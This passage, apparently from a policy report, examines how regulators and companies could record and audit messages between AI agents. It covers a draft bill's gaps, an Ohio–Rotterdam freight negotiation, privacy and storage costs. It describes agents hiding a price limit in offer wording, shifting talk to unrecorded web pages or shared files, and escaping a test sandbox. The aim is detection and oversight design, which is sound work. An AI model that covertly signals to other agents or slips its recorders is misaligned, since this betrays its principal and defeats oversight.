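As drafted, though, the bill leaves large gaps for this purpose. It covers records of actions, so an agent could log "booked hotel, $240" without the forty messages that led to the booking. The draft also excuses an agent from producing records that its user has told it to delete, which is sensible for privacy but could make investigations harder. A provider certified by an approved private body would be presumed to comply, so enforcement would depend heavily on how closely that body checked. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The bill was in committee when the firm wrote, and it deals only with consumers.

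### A contract negotiated across a border

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio needs valves shipped from Rotterdam. Its buying agent runs on a closed model rented from an American developer and has instructions to pay no more than €44,000. A Dutch freight company's agent uses an open-weight model on the company's own servers and may accept anything above €38,000. The two agents connect over TLS, and each company's recorder stores every message. After offers of €39,000 and €43,000, they agree on €41,000. The freight agent then passes the booking to its own scheduling agent.

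A breach could occur at several points, and different people would be in a position to find each one.

| Breach | What would reveal it | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent attaches a vector message or encrypted data to an offer | A format check by either recorder | Either company or its regulator |
| The buying agent hides its price limit in the wording of an offer | A re-run of the agent; a pattern of prices close to the limit | The manufacturer, with the developer's help |
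| The agents continue on a shared web page that neither firm records | Network records; terms that no recorded message explains | Either company, if it looks |
| One company deletes a message | A mismatch between the two logs | Anyone who obtains both logs |
| The freight company's agents send each other caches | The company's code and internal traffic | The freight company or a Dutch authority |

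A single offer could secretly carry the manufacturer's price limit, since six bits are enough to pick one of 64 price levels. The Dutch agent would then hold out for €44,000. Nobody reading the messages would notice, and the freight company would have little reason to complain. An outside regulator would see only ordinary prices, but the manufacturer knows its own limit and ought to become suspicious after twenty contracts all close within a few hundred euros of it. The manufacturer can then ask the developer to check the messages by recomputation, using its own instructions and seeds.

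This could happen even if neither agent is hostile. Both might have learned that deals close faster when the other side is told the limit.

The unrecorded web page would leave a different trace. If the last recorded offer was €43,000 and the signed contract is for €41,000, a message is missing from both logs. A regulator could require every term in a contract to match a recorded message. Ordinary software can check this for prices, quantities and dates.

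The border matters for internal messages. An American regulator can order the manufacturer to produce its log, but it has no direct power over servers in Rotterdam. It could ask the Dutch authorities for help, but they would need their own law to act under. Article 74 provides for joint investigations of high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in two or more EU countries, but it doesn't extend to Ohio. The EU's data protection regulation is another obstacle, because a foreign agency's order alone is not normally enough to make a European company hand over personal data.

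No rule specific to agents would currently cover this negotiation. Negotiating freight isn't on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, and Warner's bill is about consumers on large platforms. The companies would only have to keep their ordinary business and tax records, which typically include the contract but not every exchange between the two programs.

Contracts could cover much of what the law doesn't. Davis Wright Tremaine already advises companies to require their agents' suppliers to accept terms on logging and incident reporting. The manufacturer and the freight company could promise each other to keep readable records for a year, exchange hashes daily, and open both logs to an agreed auditor if either suspects a breach. A court could enforce that promise without any regulator having to act abroad. American law could then require domestic firms to include such a clause whenever their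 agents deal with a foreign company's agents. The EU uses standard contract terms in a similar way to protect personal data that leaves Europe.

The companies have their own reasons to agree. If the freight company later insists that the price was €43,000, the manufacturer's best evidence would be a readable record with matching hashes.

### Where no firm is within reach

These rules depend on an owner who can be found and who wants to comply, or at least fears a penalty. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs two agents on a home computer meets neither condition. No deployer with a compliance department is involved, the developer can't see how its model is being used, and the messages may never leave the machine. Warner's draft counts people who run their own agent as providers, so they would also have to register, but only before the agent uses a large platform's interface.

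A regulator might still have some effect where private agents deal with businesses, since these agents eventually need a payment, a delivery or an account. Banks and marketplaces could refuse agents that lack a known owner and a readable record of the transaction. Regulators would still have no way to control two agents that only talk to each other.

Agents can also leave the recorded channel while working for a firm that regulators can easily reach. OpenAI was known to own the agents that used the unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and it controlled the computers they started from. A company can reduce this risk by allowing network connections only to approved addresses and routing them all through the recorder. That may still fail, since Davis Wright Tremaine notes that these agents had escaped a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated.

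Agents can also send unapproved messages through approved addresses. An agent allowed to edit a shared spreadsheet or comment in a code repository can leave messages there for other agents. The recorder therefore has to cover everything an agent can write that another agent can read, including a lot of material that people don't normally think of as messages.

### Trade secrets, personal data and storage

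A full record of a negotiation includes each side's limit, its fallback offers and perhaps its other customers' prices. Companies will resist giving that to an official, and more strongly to an auditor who also works for competitors. The AI Act requires authorities to keep what they obtain confidential. A regulator could also ask for less, starting with hashes and message sizes, moving to the text of particular messages when something doesn't match, and looking at the agents' private instructions only if it needs to re-run the model. Inspectors could read the instructions and re-run the model on the company's premises, and take away only the result.

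Investigators want to keep complete logs because a private meaning or a slow leak may not be discovered until a year later. But data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal information once they no longer need it, and six months of messages between a clinic's agents would contain many diagnoses. One compromise is to encrypt each person's details in the log with a separate key and destroy that key when the details must be deleted. The rest of the log stays readable and its hashes stay valid, but inspectors can no longer read those details.

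Storage is cheap if the messages are text. The earlier example of 10 million messages a day, at 300 tokens or about 1.2 kilobytes each, produces 2.2 terabytes in six months. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, close to what large cloud services have charged for ordinary storage, keeping that much costs about $44 a month. Keeping what the inspector needs for a re-run costs more. If each message had 20,000 tokens of instructions and history behind it, storing that material too would add roughly 146 terabytes to the six-month archive and $2,900 to the monthly bill, though much of it repeats and would compress well.

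Vectors would cost far more to store. A 300-token cache from Qwen3-8B takes up about 44 megabytes, so six months of the same traffic would fill about 80 petabytes and cost around $1.6 million a month to keep. A company that sent caches and kept them for later translation would be paying that for records that nobody could yet read with confidence.

Most of the cost of keeping text records would be staff to answer requests, remove names, protect the archive from thieves and explain to inspectors what the agents were doing. A large bank already employs people to do this, but a twenty-person importer doesn't. For the importer to comply, the law would probably have to let the company that sold it the agents keep the records on its behalf.
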